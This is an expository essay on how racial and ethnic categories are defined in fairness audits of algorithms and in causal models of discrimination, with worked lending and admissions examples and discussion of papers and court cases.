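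Rajiv Movva and colleagues studied about 418,000 emergency department visits in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023). They compared how well risk scores worked for 26 detailed groups, such as Chinese and Indian patients, and for the broad races that contain them. Performance often varied more within a broad race than between broad races, so an audit that used only the broad races would have missed much of the inequality.

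The "white" category can hide differences too. Mickel (2024) notes in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that an auditor cannot tell whether a model works badly for people of Middle Eastern descent if the data list them as white. N-IUSSP's *White immigrants to the U.S. are no longer what they used to be* describes a 2025 study that divided white American adults by world region of birth and found considerable variation in their health.

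### Five ways to define an ethnic minority in Germany

Most European censuses do not record race, so auditors there have to use other information, such as citizenship or a parent's birthplace. In *Ethnic Classifications in Algorithmic Fairness*, Jaime and Kern (2024) used the 2018 round of a large German household survey to test how much this choice matters. They trained models to predict four things about each person: whether they had a high income, were unemployed, had private health insurance, or lived in a household that was paying off a loan. The models' inputs included age, sex, education and marital status, but none of the ethnic classifications.

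They then checked the same predictions against five definitions of an ethnic minority. The last covers people from parts of the survey that specifically recruited immigrants or refugees. The two right-hand columns show balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates among people who have the outcome and people who don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Who counts as a minority | People | High income | Unemployment |
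|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad and moved to Germany | 8,154 | 0.716 | 0.734 |
| Moved to Germany, or has a parent who did | 9,985 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Nationality is not German | 6,401 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| First or second citizenship is not German | 7,423 | 0.718 | 0.723 |
| In a migrant sample of the survey | 7,259 | 0.746 | 0.732 |
| Everyone in the survey | | 0.780 | 0.839 |

The models did worse for minorities under every definition, but the size of the gap varied. Jaime and Kern found the largest gaps for foreign nationals in three of the four tasks. For high income, some measures of unfairness were twice as large for foreign nationals as for the migrant samples, so an auditor with a fixed limit could pass or fail the same model depending on the definition. For loans, the gaps were largest in the migrant samples, where the model did no better than guessing, but that model was weak overall,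 with a score of only 0.582.

The five definitions cover different, overlapping groups. About 5,200 people met all five, but 891 counted as a minority only because a parent had moved to Germany. The survey's migrant samples also reflect how its staff recruited people, so being in one isn't an ethnic category in the ordinary sense. A model can be fairly accurate for the children of immigrants and inaccurate for foreign nationals, and both results can be correct.

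The best definition depends on how the harm might occur. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials used an algorithm that treated citizenship as a risk factor for fraud, so an auditor would want to compare citizens with noncitizens. An employer who rejects applicants with Turkish surnames would reject citizens too, so an audit based on citizenship would miss many of the people affected. Jaime and Kern recommend testing both a narrow and a broad definition.

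### People who belong to more than one group

Of the 24 papers that named specific races, only three explained how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out. A researcher comparing Black and white people could also assign someone who is both to both groups, or only to the Black group, as federal civil rights agencies have done.

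Suppose a lender receives applications from 170 people who would repay their loans. It approves 35 of the 50 who are only Black (70%), 85 of the 100 who are only white (85%) and 18 of the 20 who are both (90%).

| Rule for the 20 people | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, or give them their own category | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Count them in both groups | 76% | 86% | 10 points |
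| Count them only as Black | 76% | 85% | 9 points |

Each rule is defensible, and a lender that wanted a small gap could pick the third without saying so. If the lender had approved few of these 20 people, the third rule would have made the gap larger. The problem will grow as more Americans report several races.

People who are Hispanic and also Black or white pose a similar problem. *Estimating the Potential Impact of Combined Race and Ethnicity Reporting* compares the long-term earnings of immigrants from the same country who describe their race and ethnicity differently. Some of these differences in earnings will be hard to detect when federal surveys replace separate questions about race and ethnicity with one combined question.

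### Which measure of race reflects inequality best?

Some sociologists have tried to settle the choice of categories by testing which ones best predict inequality. Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, compared five measures using a 2006 national survey with extra Black, Hispanic and Asian participants. They looked at how well each measure predicted household income, education and people's own ratings of their health. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* describes the five measures:

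- the census list of seven categories, with Hispanic origin kept separate
- the same list with Hispanic added as a category
- a "pentagon" of white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
- three ranked groups, called "Whites", "Honorary Whites" and "Collective Black"
- a rating of skin color, regardless of ancestry

The pentagon did best overall and skin color did worst. Howell and Emerson recommended the five categories to researchers who study racial inequality.

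A larger comparison, *A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026), tested 29 ways of coding race with data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, the survey at the center of the dispute over changing racial labels. It compared how well the codings accounted for wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men, using scores that reward a close fit to the data and penalize extra categories. The best coding varied with the outcome, the sex of the participants and the score. It rarely grouped all multiracial people, or all Hispanic people, into a single category.

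The survey's default race variable never ranked first. It has three categories: Black, Hispanic, and everyone else. Survey staff told interviewers to code Filipinos as Hispanic, and many researchers have since relabeled "everyone else" as "white", although that group includes Asian and Native American people. Under the default coding, Hispanic men appear to have a higher unemployment rate than men in the third group. When Williams-Baron and Saperstein used men's self-reported race from 2002, white and Hispanic men had almost the same rate (about 3.6%), and Native American men had a higher rate.

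Two measures together usually worked better than one. For example, the predicted share of women identifying as Black who had been suspended or expelled from school fell from 29.2% to 21.9% when the analysis also included whether interviewers had seen them as Black. Williams-Baron and Saperstein take this as a sign that teachers' perceptions of race affect school discipline. This evidence is indirect, because the interviewers were not the teachers and met many of these women after they had left school.

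A way of coding race can fit the data well and still exaggerate the effect of race on employment. If losing a job makes someone more likely to identify as black, as Saperstein's earlier work suggests, then race measured in 2002 will predict unemployment a few years later partly because earlier unemployment influenced the label. It is probably better to match the measure to the kind of discrimination under study, as in Roth's scheme, and use fit as a secondary check.

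### Skin tone instead of race

Researchers who study face-recognition software have often replaced race with skin tone. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

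Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because they considered racial labels unstable and skin type more visually precise. They also chose it because default camera settings suit lighter skin. If poor exposure causes errors, skin tone is closer to the cause than the race a person reports on a census form. Skin tone also makes it easier to compare people from countries with different racial categories.

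But skin tone is hard to measure. The same face can look lighter or darker in a photograph depending on the lighting and camera. The first version of the Fitzpatrick scale covered only white skin, and the current one still has few types for dark skin. In 2022 Google released a ten-shade scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk to represent darker skin better.

Skin tone also leaves out other features that people and software may respond to. In 2016 a New Zealand passport website rejected a photograph of a man of Asian descent because its software misclassified his eyes as closed. An audit that compared only light and dark skin could have put him in the same group as white applicants and missed the problem. Mickel explains that in Latin America, hair and facial features also affect whether others see someone as Black, so two people with similar skin tones can belong to different races.

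*Gender Shades* studied skin type itself, but some later researchers have used skin type as a substitute for race, which is harder to justify. In Howell and Emerson's comparison, skin color was the weakest predictor of income, education and health. *Contexts* takes this to suggest that such inequalities depend on membership in a racial group and not on appearance. That goes too far, because skin color can still matter within a group even if it is a weak predictor overall. Among young Black adults in the United States, higher social status tends to go with better self-reported health for those with lighter skin, but with worse self-reported health for those with darker skin. An auditor of face-recognition software would do well to record both race and skin tone.

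### Why researchers keep coarse categories

The best argument for coarse categories is that estimates for small groups are unreliable. In the merging example, the lender approved 4 of the 10 repayers in the second subgroup. A standard 95% confidence interval for that approval rate runs from about 12% to 74%. For the merged group, where the lender approved 32 of 40 repayers, the interval runs from about 64% to 91%.

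A sample of ten people can be enough to detect a very large gap, since the first interval lies entirely below the 80% approval rate in group 0. But the auditor could not tell whether the subgroup was slightly or severely worse off. If the lender had approved 6 of the 10, the interval would have been about 26% to 88%, which includes 80%, so the auditor could not have ruled out equal treatment. To estimate a rate near 40% to within 10 points, the auditor would need about 90 repayers from that subgroup.

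Medical researchers face this problem even with broad groups. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* tested a model that predicts whether cancer will return. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.75 for all patients, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.77. For Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients together, the interval was 0.64 to 0.79, so the model might have worked slightly better for them or much worse. Splitting this group would have made the estimates even less certain.

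Testing many groups produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 26 groups separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about one apparent disparity even if the model treats everyone equally. Splitting a broad group also weakens the evidence against someone who discriminates against the whole group, such as a landlord who turns away everyone he thinks looks Asian.

Shared categories also make results easier to compare. A gap between Black and white borrowers at one bank cannot be compared directly with a gap between white and non-white borrowers at another. Countries are hard to compare for the same reason: Britain asks people for their ethnic group, the Netherlands relies on birthplace and parentage, and France bars collecting ethnic data.

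These are good reasons to report results for broad groups, but weaker reasons to collect only broad labels. A lender that records "Hmong" can later count the applicant as Asian, and can combine several years of data until the smaller group is large enough to study. If it recorded only "Asian", it would have to ask its applicants again to learn which of them are Hmong.

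## Race and sex as variables in causal models of discrimination

Demographic parity and equal opportunity compare observed rates between groups, so a lender can't use them to determine whether it turned someone down because of her race or because of something that differs between races, such as income. To separate the two, some researchers draw a diagram of what causes what, then ask how the same person would have fared with a different race or sex. Critics object that this question has no clear meaning, because much of what researchers hold constant when they ask it is part of what race or sex is.

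### Direct and indirect effects at Berkeley

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs but only 35% of the women. When statisticians compared men and women within each department, the gap disappeared, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments with many applicants for each place.

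Two imaginary departments are enough to reproduce the overall figures.

| | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted | Admission rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 600 | 360 | 375 | 225 | 60% |
| English | 400 | 80 | 625 | 125 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the best-known version of these diagrams, draws the Berkeley case with three arrows. Sex influences which department people choose, the department influences their chance of admission, and sex may also influence admission directly, if a committee prefers men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write this as two equations:

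- Department = f(Sex)
- Admission = g(Sex, Department)

An intervention, in Pearl's sense, replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the other unchanged. The intervention do(Department = math) assigns everyone to math, whatever they would have chosen, while the committees decide as before. A model that allows this is modular, meaning one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

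Interventions make it possible to separate the effects of sex that run through department choice from those that do not.

- Controlled direct effect: send everyone to math, and compare admissions when every form says "male" with admissions when every form says "female". The rate is 60% either way, so the effect is zero.
- Natural direct effect: let women apply where they really did, but write "male" on their forms. They still get in at a rate of 35%, so this effect is also zero.
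- Indirect effect: leave "female" on the forms, but have women choose departments as men do. Their admission rate rises from 35% to 44%, an effect of 9 points.

Pearl equates the direct effect with intentional discrimination, and by that standard neither imaginary department discriminated. The calculation assumes that the men and women who apply to a department are equally qualified. If the women who applied to math were better than the men, equal admission rates would conceal a preference for men.

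### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and three co-authors used the same tools in 2017 to define a fair prediction. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here, a is the person's actual group, x is the rest of their data, and y is any prediction the model could make. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the model would have made if the person had belonged to group a′ and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. The definition requires each prediction to be equally likely whether the person belongs to a or a′.

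Suppose applicants' yearly income, in thousands of dollars, follows the equation

Income = 50 − 10A + U

where A is 0 or 1 and U stands for everything about an applicant that does not depend on the group. A lender approves anyone who earns at least 50. An applicant in group 1 earns 45, so the lender rejects her. Finding out what would have happened to her in group 0 takes three steps:

1. Use her data to find U. Since 45 = 50 − 10 + U, her U is 5.
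2. Change A from 1 to 0 and keep U at 5.
3. Recalculate her income, which is now 55, and the lender's decision, which is now to approve.

The lender's rule is counterfactually unfair, even though it never uses A. The lender could satisfy the definition by approving everyone whose U is at least 0. But that rule amounts to an income cutoff of 50 for group 0 and 40 for group 1, and US law generally forbids lenders from setting separate cutoffs by race.

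Counterfactual fairness counts A's effect on the prediction through every path. A model that copied the decisions of the two imaginary departments would therefore fail, because some women who chose English would have chosen math if they had been men. Later versions let researchers declare some paths acceptable. All versions need something like the 10 in the income equation, which is a claim about how much more this applicant would have earned as a member of the other group, and nobody can observe that difference directly.

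### Is sex separable from its effects?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such claims depend on a mistake about what sex is. Their argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. To measure sex discrimination causally, a researcher must put sex and its supposed effects in one model, which requires sex to be separable from them.
2. Many of these "effects", such as who applies to math and whom people expect to be good at it, are part of what makes sex the social status it is.
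3. If you change part of what makes something what it is, you change the thing itself.
4. Sex is therefore not separable from these effects, and the counterfactual "the same person, but of a different sex" is ill-formed.

They call the relation in the second premise constitutive. A water molecule's hydrogen atoms, for example, are part of the molecule, and if a chemist removes one, what remains is no longer water. A cause instead comes before its effect and produces it, as when a rock hits a window and breaks it.

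Religion is the easiest example of this idea. A researcher might try to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from Sunday Mass, the pope's authority and belief in the resurrection. In a modular model, she could replace every Catholic's Sunday Mass with Saturday synagogue services and leave Catholicism's other effects unchanged. But a religion whose members all did this would not be the Catholicism we know.

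To show that sex is similar, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a professor who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but not the kind of wrong that leads societies to protect a group. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from math, and everyone expected less of them in the subject, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination in the full sense. The patterns that Pearl's diagram treats as effects of sex therefore make the direct effect of sex on admissions worth worrying about.

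The example shows that these patterns matter morally, but not quite that they are part of sex. Poverty is bad largely because of what it does to people, yet poor health can still be an effect of poverty rather than part of it. Someone could likewise hold that sex is a bodily trait and that sex discrimination is serious because of the unjust consequences societies have attached to sex.

The conclusion also applies more strongly to some counterfactuals than to others. The natural direct effect at Berkeley only requires a committee to read the same application with a different sex marked, which is easy to imagine and could even be tried. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can change such features for individuals, but they object that the result is little evidence of whether admissions were discriminatory in a society that associates math with men. The objection that the question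 is ill-formed is harder to answer for counterfactual fairness, which depends on what a person's income would have been after a lifetime in another group.

They suggest that researchers draw diagrams of what constitutes a category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. They do not explain how to estimate anything from such a diagram, so an auditor could not yet use one in place of one of Pearl's causal diagrams.

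### Identical résumés, different names

Courts ask a similar counterfactual question about race. An American appeals court wrote in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* that an employment case depends on whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if everything else had been the same. Pearl cites this passage to support his view, according to Phenomenal World (2019).

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the test of discrimination that changes only a person's race and checks whether their treatment changes. In a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, Murphy puts on white makeup and finds that shopkeepers give him free newspapers and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The sketch resembles an experiment in which the same man appears as two races. Statisticians had long doubted that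 race could be a cause, because no experimenter can assign it to anyone. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the real difficulty is that a white Eddie Murphy would have had a different upbringing, schooling and career, so he would not be the same man with one thing changed. She compares isolating the effect of race to looking for the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, language and institutions.

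In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Greg, or a Black-sounding name, such as Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped those with Black-sounding names.

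Kohler-Hausmann agrees that this is evidence of discrimination but denies that it measures the effect of race alone, because an employer who thinks an applicant is Black may read the same degree or job history differently. On her account, we recognize the result as discrimination because we already believe that people with these credentials deserve the same response whatever their race. "Discrimination" is what philosophers call a thick concept because, like "cruel", it both describes and judges an action.

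Everyone in this debate thinks the employers discriminated, so the dispute over what the experiment measured has little practical effect. The same dispute matters more when the evidence comes from ordinary records, because an analyst then has to decide which differences between people to adjust for.

### Perceived race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of perceived race. On their account, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed what employers believed about the applicants, and the 50% difference measures the effect of that belief. Because a belief can change in a moment, researchers don't have to imagine a white Eddie Murphy. Under this approach, they should adjust only for facts settled before the decision-maker perceived the person's race.

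The Justice Department sued the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, over his deputies' treatment of Latino drivers, and its expert analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. In 2015 the judge ruled against the government, partly because the expert had not adjusted for differences such as how drivers behaved toward the deputies. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, such an adjustment could hide discrimination, because a driver may be reacting to how a deputy treats him, and the deputy may describe his behavior unfavorably to justify an arrest.

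Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceived race has the same problem as race. Take a prosecutor who decides whether to file charges. The quantity that researchers want is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 if not, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (black or white), and X covers the other features of the case. E is the average over many cases. The formula requires X to be the same on both sides, but studies have found that Black-sounding names also make people think of poverty and criminal records.

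Suppose that prosecutors charge 60% of the people they perceive as Black and 50% of those they perceive as white in otherwise similar cases. When the files state everyone's income, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If perceiving someone as Black includes assuming that he is poor, the full effect of perceived race is 10 points, and adjusting for income removes part of it. A researcher might still report 6 points, arguing that prosecutors may legitimately consider income. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to this in principle, but they argue that researchers present a moral judgment about what prosecutors may consider as if it were a technical choice, and that they should state and defend that judgment.

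Greiner and Rubin's proposal works well for deciding what happened in one encounter, but defining the effect requires this kind of judgment. The proposal also deliberately leaves out earlier events, such as discrimination that kept an applicant out of good schools, because the present employer's perception did not cause them.

### Race as a bundle of sticks

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a set of components such as skin color, name, dialect and neighborhood. An experimenter can change one component, though nobody can change the whole set. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the name, so on this account they measured the effect of one component of race.

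Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the sticks in the bundle are independent. If a stick has its effects because of its place in the bundle, changing it may alter what the others mean. An experimenter who flooded a city with résumés from men called Jamal might even change how employers there understood the name. The worry is reasonable for large social changes, but a few thousand résumés spread over two cities would probably not have that effect.

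A more serious gap is that Sen and Wasow do not explain which elements belong in the bundle that makes up race or how each relates to the whole. Employers might also treat Gregs differently from Geoffreys, but nobody would call the difference an effect of race. The names were useful to Bertrand and Mullainathan because employers could infer race from them.

### Signals of race

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for their résumé experiment using birth certificates and a survey of how people perceived the names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because people in the survey did not recognize them as Black. Weinberger (2023) builds on that information in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. On his account, the experiment measured the effect of race on callbacks through a signal.

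His model has a category C (race), a signal S (the name) and an outcome Y (a callback). Outside the experiment, S usually has one value for Black applicants and another for white ones. The experimenter changes S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and leaves C as it is. Art dealers could use the same method to test whether authenticity raises a painting's price. They could describe a real Rembrandt as a forgery and see what buyers offer, even though they cannot turn a forgery into a Rembrandt. People decide how much authenticity is worth, but a painting's authenticity is distinct from the label beside it.

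The method also applies to studies in which researchers don't invent a signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when officers can rarely see a driver's race. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race to choose whom to stop.

Signal manipulation works best when there are few signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People may judge a smile differently in a man, so this does not show that sex made no difference to how people judged Clinton. But if the actor had smiled less, he would no longer have been repeating her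 performance. Weinberger concedes that when the list of signals becomes open-ended, the causal question loses its meaning.

He nonetheless thinks the law needs causal tests. The law usually lets an employer reject someone out of dislike, so a court has to determine whether the employer rejected the person for that reason or because of race. Kohler-Hausmann could answer that courts can do this by asking what the employer's conduct meant, but an employer accused of discrimination would still want to show that it rejected white applicants with the same record.

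### When the employer is mistaken about someone's race

Weinberger's signals have to track people's actual race, as their society understands it. He accepts the controversial consequence that a white applicant has not suffered racial discrimination if an employer rejects him in the mistaken belief that he is Black.

Some American courts have ruled the same way. Nathanial Burrage, a Black employee of FedEx Freight, sued the company after coworkers harassed him as a "Mexican". The court sided with the company because he was not Mexican. Other courts have protected people in his position.

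Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, use cases in which the discriminator mistakes the victim's race to argue that the victim's actual race is not the best explanation even in ordinary cases. They imagine an employer who sees the name Jamal on an application and rejects it. In one version Jamal is Black, and in the other he is white. The employer has the same thoughts and acts for the same reason in both versions, so the same explanation should cover both. Jamal's being Black cannot be that explanation, because in one version he is white. The employer's belief that Jamal is Black explains both rejections, and adding his actual race does not improve the explanation.

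One objection is that an earlier cause is still a cause even if a later one would have been enough. If Jamal is Black, that may be why his parents gave him the name that led to the employer's belief. Singh and Wodak reply that they are explaining the employer's reasons, which are only part of the causal history. They imagine a woman who is a Mormon indirectly because she is Black. An employer who does not know her race rejects her because he dislikes Mormons. Her race is one cause of the rejection, but the discrimination is religious.

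This seems right for single decisions by people, and it supports recording observed race when studying those decisions. Singh and Wodak point out that it does not show that races are unreal. It is also harder to apply to an algorithm, because a lending model has no beliefs or reasons. The lender's state of mind is also not enough to explain why its Black applicants have lower incomes.

### Race as a higher-level variable

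*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that race can be a cause even if it consists partly of features such as names and schooling. The paper rejects the first premise of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, that race or sex must appear in the same model as the features that make it up. A researcher can put the features in one model and race in another, then specify how the two models correspond.

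Their simplest example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model has a variable for an object's exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet or cyan. A coarser model has only "red" and "blue". The rule that translates shades into colors is called an alignment.

The coarse model is a proper abstraction of the detailed one if the alignment is causally consistent. To check this, follow two routes and compare the results:

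1. Change the object from crimson to cyan in the detailed model. The bird stops pecking.
2. Translate the change first, so that crimson to cyan becomes red to blue, and make it in the coarse model. The bird stops pecking there too.

The results match, as they would for any other pair of shades. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, "red" would have no single effect, and the alignment would fail the test. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, but this is not a problem because color and shade are never in the same model.

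In a model of hiring, the low-level features might include appearance, ancestry, name, education and neighborhood, and the alignment translates each combination of them into a race. Race causes a worse outcome if a change in these features that amounts to a change of race makes the outcome worse. The résumé experiment then measures the effect of race itself, provided that

P(callback | do(Race 1)) − P(callback | do(Race 2)) = P(callback | do(Résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(Résumé 2))

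The left side is the effect of race, and the right side is what Bertrand and Mullainathan measured by changing names. Mossé and colleagues show what must be true for the experiment to support its usual interpretation, but they do not claim to have shown that the two sides are equal.

They think their abstraction model handles the problem better than Weinberger's signals do. His method would work in general only if he treated every feature linked to race as a signal of it and none as part of it. This leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that philosophers call thin constructionism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold a thick version, in which social facts such as a person's position in the housing and job markets are part of their race. The abstraction model allows either view, because a researcher can include as many or as few features in the alignment as her theory requires.

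### Choices that the abstraction model leaves open

A researcher who uses the abstraction model still has to decide which features belong in the alignment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether firing a man for being gay is sex discrimination. The majority said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", but the justices disagreed about which thing to change. The majority compared the man with a woman who is attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman who is attracted to women, whom the employer would have fired too.

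The features may also have different effects. Suppose that changing Greg to Jamal lowers the callback rate by 3 points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 8 points. Some of the second drop may be due to Harvard's prestige. Even so, the researcher has to decide how to combine the two figures and whether they are close enough to count as one effect. Mossé and colleagues suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the average effect be close to almost all of the individual effects. They consider it an open question whether any plausible account of race meets this standard across many settings. If employers, police and landlords respond to quite different features, race may be a poor causal variable even though it is mathematically possible to treat it as one.

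The researcher also has to choose whom to compare. An experiment might send a man and a woman to interviews in identical skirts. Kohler-Hausmann treats this as a faulty test of sex discrimination, because clothing means different things on men and women. Mossé and colleagues reply that it is a good test of whether employers treat men who break norms of dress worse than women who follow them. Whether an employer owes these two people the same treatment is a moral question. Identical résumés can raise a similar problem, because a résumé that is typical of white applicants may be unusual among Black applicants.

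Finally, "because of race" can refer to two different counterfactuals. If a girl's parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child, one can ask whether they would allow it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. Similarly, a rejected applicant might have succeeded if he had been white, or if being Black had meant something different. Mossé and colleagues think critics of causal models are often asking the second question. They argue that this question is also causal, and that researchers can study it by changing the alignment. But present-day data may provide little evidence about how employers would behave under different norms.

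### When acting on a correlate is acting on race

An employer can infer something about race from a name or a face, but a lending model may use only data correlated with race, such as the applicant's neighborhood. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on such data is a decision based on race. She thinks the usual approach, which tries to separate the causal effects of race from one another, cannot answer this.

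Her own answer relies on thick constructionism, the view that to belong to a race is to occupy a social position because of certain physical traits. On this view, statistical patterns show what that position is, and acting on the patterns that make it up is acting on race. If living in a poor, segregated neighborhood is part of the position of Black Americans, a lender that rejects people for living there is acting on race, even if it has deleted column A. Lactose intolerance is also more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, but it is presumably not part of that position, so it would only be correlated with race.

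If US courts adopted this view, they might treat many cases of disparate impact as disparate treatment, which federal agencies still act against. This would be a large change, because courts currently define disparate treatment by intent. The view also needs a limit, because otherwise a lender that considers income would be acting on race in nearly every decision. Black Americans have lower average incomes than white Americans, and this is surely part of their social position.

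Hu and Kohler-Hausmann had already said that acting on a protected category is not always wrong. A lender could therefore accept that income is part of what race is and still defend using income, because it helps show whether someone can afford the repayments. It would be harder for the lender to defend using neighborhood to distinguish between two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history.

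## The dilemma between using racial labels and ignoring them

A lender that wants to treat people of different races fairly can record their race or leave it out. Benthall and Haynes argue that both choices help preserve racial inequality, because a model without race repeats the inequality already in its data, and a model with race strengthens the racial categories behind that inequality. The danger of leaving race out is easy to demonstrate, but the danger of recording it is harder to establish and seems to depend mostly on what institutions do with the label.

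### The cycle behind the dilemma

Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle with four steps. An imaginary family looking for a house in the 1930s can illustrate it.

1. People assign someone to a racial category. A loan officer sees the family as Black.
2. Institutions separate people by category, both socially and in space. The officer refuses the family a mortgage in a white neighborhood, so they rent in a Black one.
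3. The separated groups have unequal opportunities. The family's neighborhood has poorer schools and more police, and they own no house that could gain value.
4. People take the unequal results as grounds for the category. A later loan officer notices that Black applicants have less wealth and more arrests, and expects less of the next one.

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva to explain how people come to find such results reasonable. They may say that everyone naturally prefers to live among their own kind, or that a group's culture holds it back, but both explanations leave out the refused mortgage.

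A model trained on this city's records without race will learn that people from the Black neighborhood repay less often. It will turn more of them down, which adds to the inequality in step 3. A model that uses race needs a label for each person, so somebody has to repeat step 1. Benthall and Haynes think this labeling reifies the category even when the purpose is to reduce inequality.

The argument does not show that using racial labels and ignoring them are equally bad, because the amount of inequality a model repeats and the degree to which a label strengthens a racial category can both be large or small.

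Race apparently also affects people's chances where families live side by side, so separation is only part of the mechanism. Benthall and Haynes cite research by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues on Black and white children who live on the same city block, attend the same school and have parents with similar incomes. The Black children still move up in income less often than the white children, entirely because of a gap among boys.

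### How a model recovers race from other data

Among the same 200 loan applicants, 60 of the 100 in group 0 would repay, and 40 of the 100 in group 1 would. The lender now deletes column A and uses only whether applicants live in the north or south of town and whether they use Bank X or Bank Y. In group 0, 80% live in the north and 70% use Bank X. In group 1, 20% live in the north and 30% use Bank X. Suppose that within each group, neighborhood, bank and repayment are unrelated to one another.

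| Neighborhood and bank | Applicants | Share in group 1 | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, Bank X | 62 | 10% | 58% |
| North, Bank Y | 38 | 37% | 53% |
| South, Bank X | 38 | 63% | 47% |
| South, Bank Y | 62 | 90% | 42% |

Someone who knew only an applicant's neighborhood could guess their group correctly 80% of the time, and someone who knew only their bank could do so 70% of the time. Someone who knew both could guess that a southern customer of Bank Y is in group 1 and be right 90% of the time. If the lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it approves all 100 northerners, 80 from group 0 and 20 from group 1.

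In this example, living in the north predicts repayment only because it carries information about the group, not because it makes anyone more likely to repay. Deleting neighborhood as well would still leave the bank as an input, which carries some of the same information, and real models can have hundreds of inputs.

### What makes a variable a racial proxy

Almost everything a company might record in the United States carries some information about race, so lawyers and programmers who want to exclude racial proxies from a model need a narrower definition of a proxy. In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, Gamal (2026) argues that no formal property can define one, so someone has to make a political judgment about which links with race matter. She thinks judges and programmers usually hide this judgment by treating the answer as obvious.

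Her examples show courts using several tests. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaiian election in which only descendants of people living in the islands in 1778 could vote. A mostly white person with one such ancestor qualified, while a Polynesian whose family arrived later did not. The Court still called ancestry a proxy for race, reasoning that the state was using it for a racial purpose.

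In *Williams v. Dart*, a federal appeals court looked at correlation and local history to decide what could be a proxy for race. The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had kept people in jail after judges granted them bail, and about four in five of them were Black. The court accepted neighborhood and arrest history as plausible proxies because Chicago is highly segregated and its police had allegedly arrested Black people disproportionately. It did not reach the same conclusion about the charges people faced, although these also correlate with race. The court that ruled against Chastity Jones over her dreadlocks instead asked whether people can change the trait.

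Justice Clarence Thomas used an even stricter standard for racial proxies in 2023. He described laws that helped "freedmen" after the Civil War as race-neutral because some Black Americans had never been slaves. Gamal points out that hardly any variable matches race perfectly, so by this reasoning almost nothing would count as a proxy.

The loan example does suggest a formal test. A variable X is purely a proxy if it tells the lender nothing more about repayment once the lender knows the group:

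P(Y = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | A)

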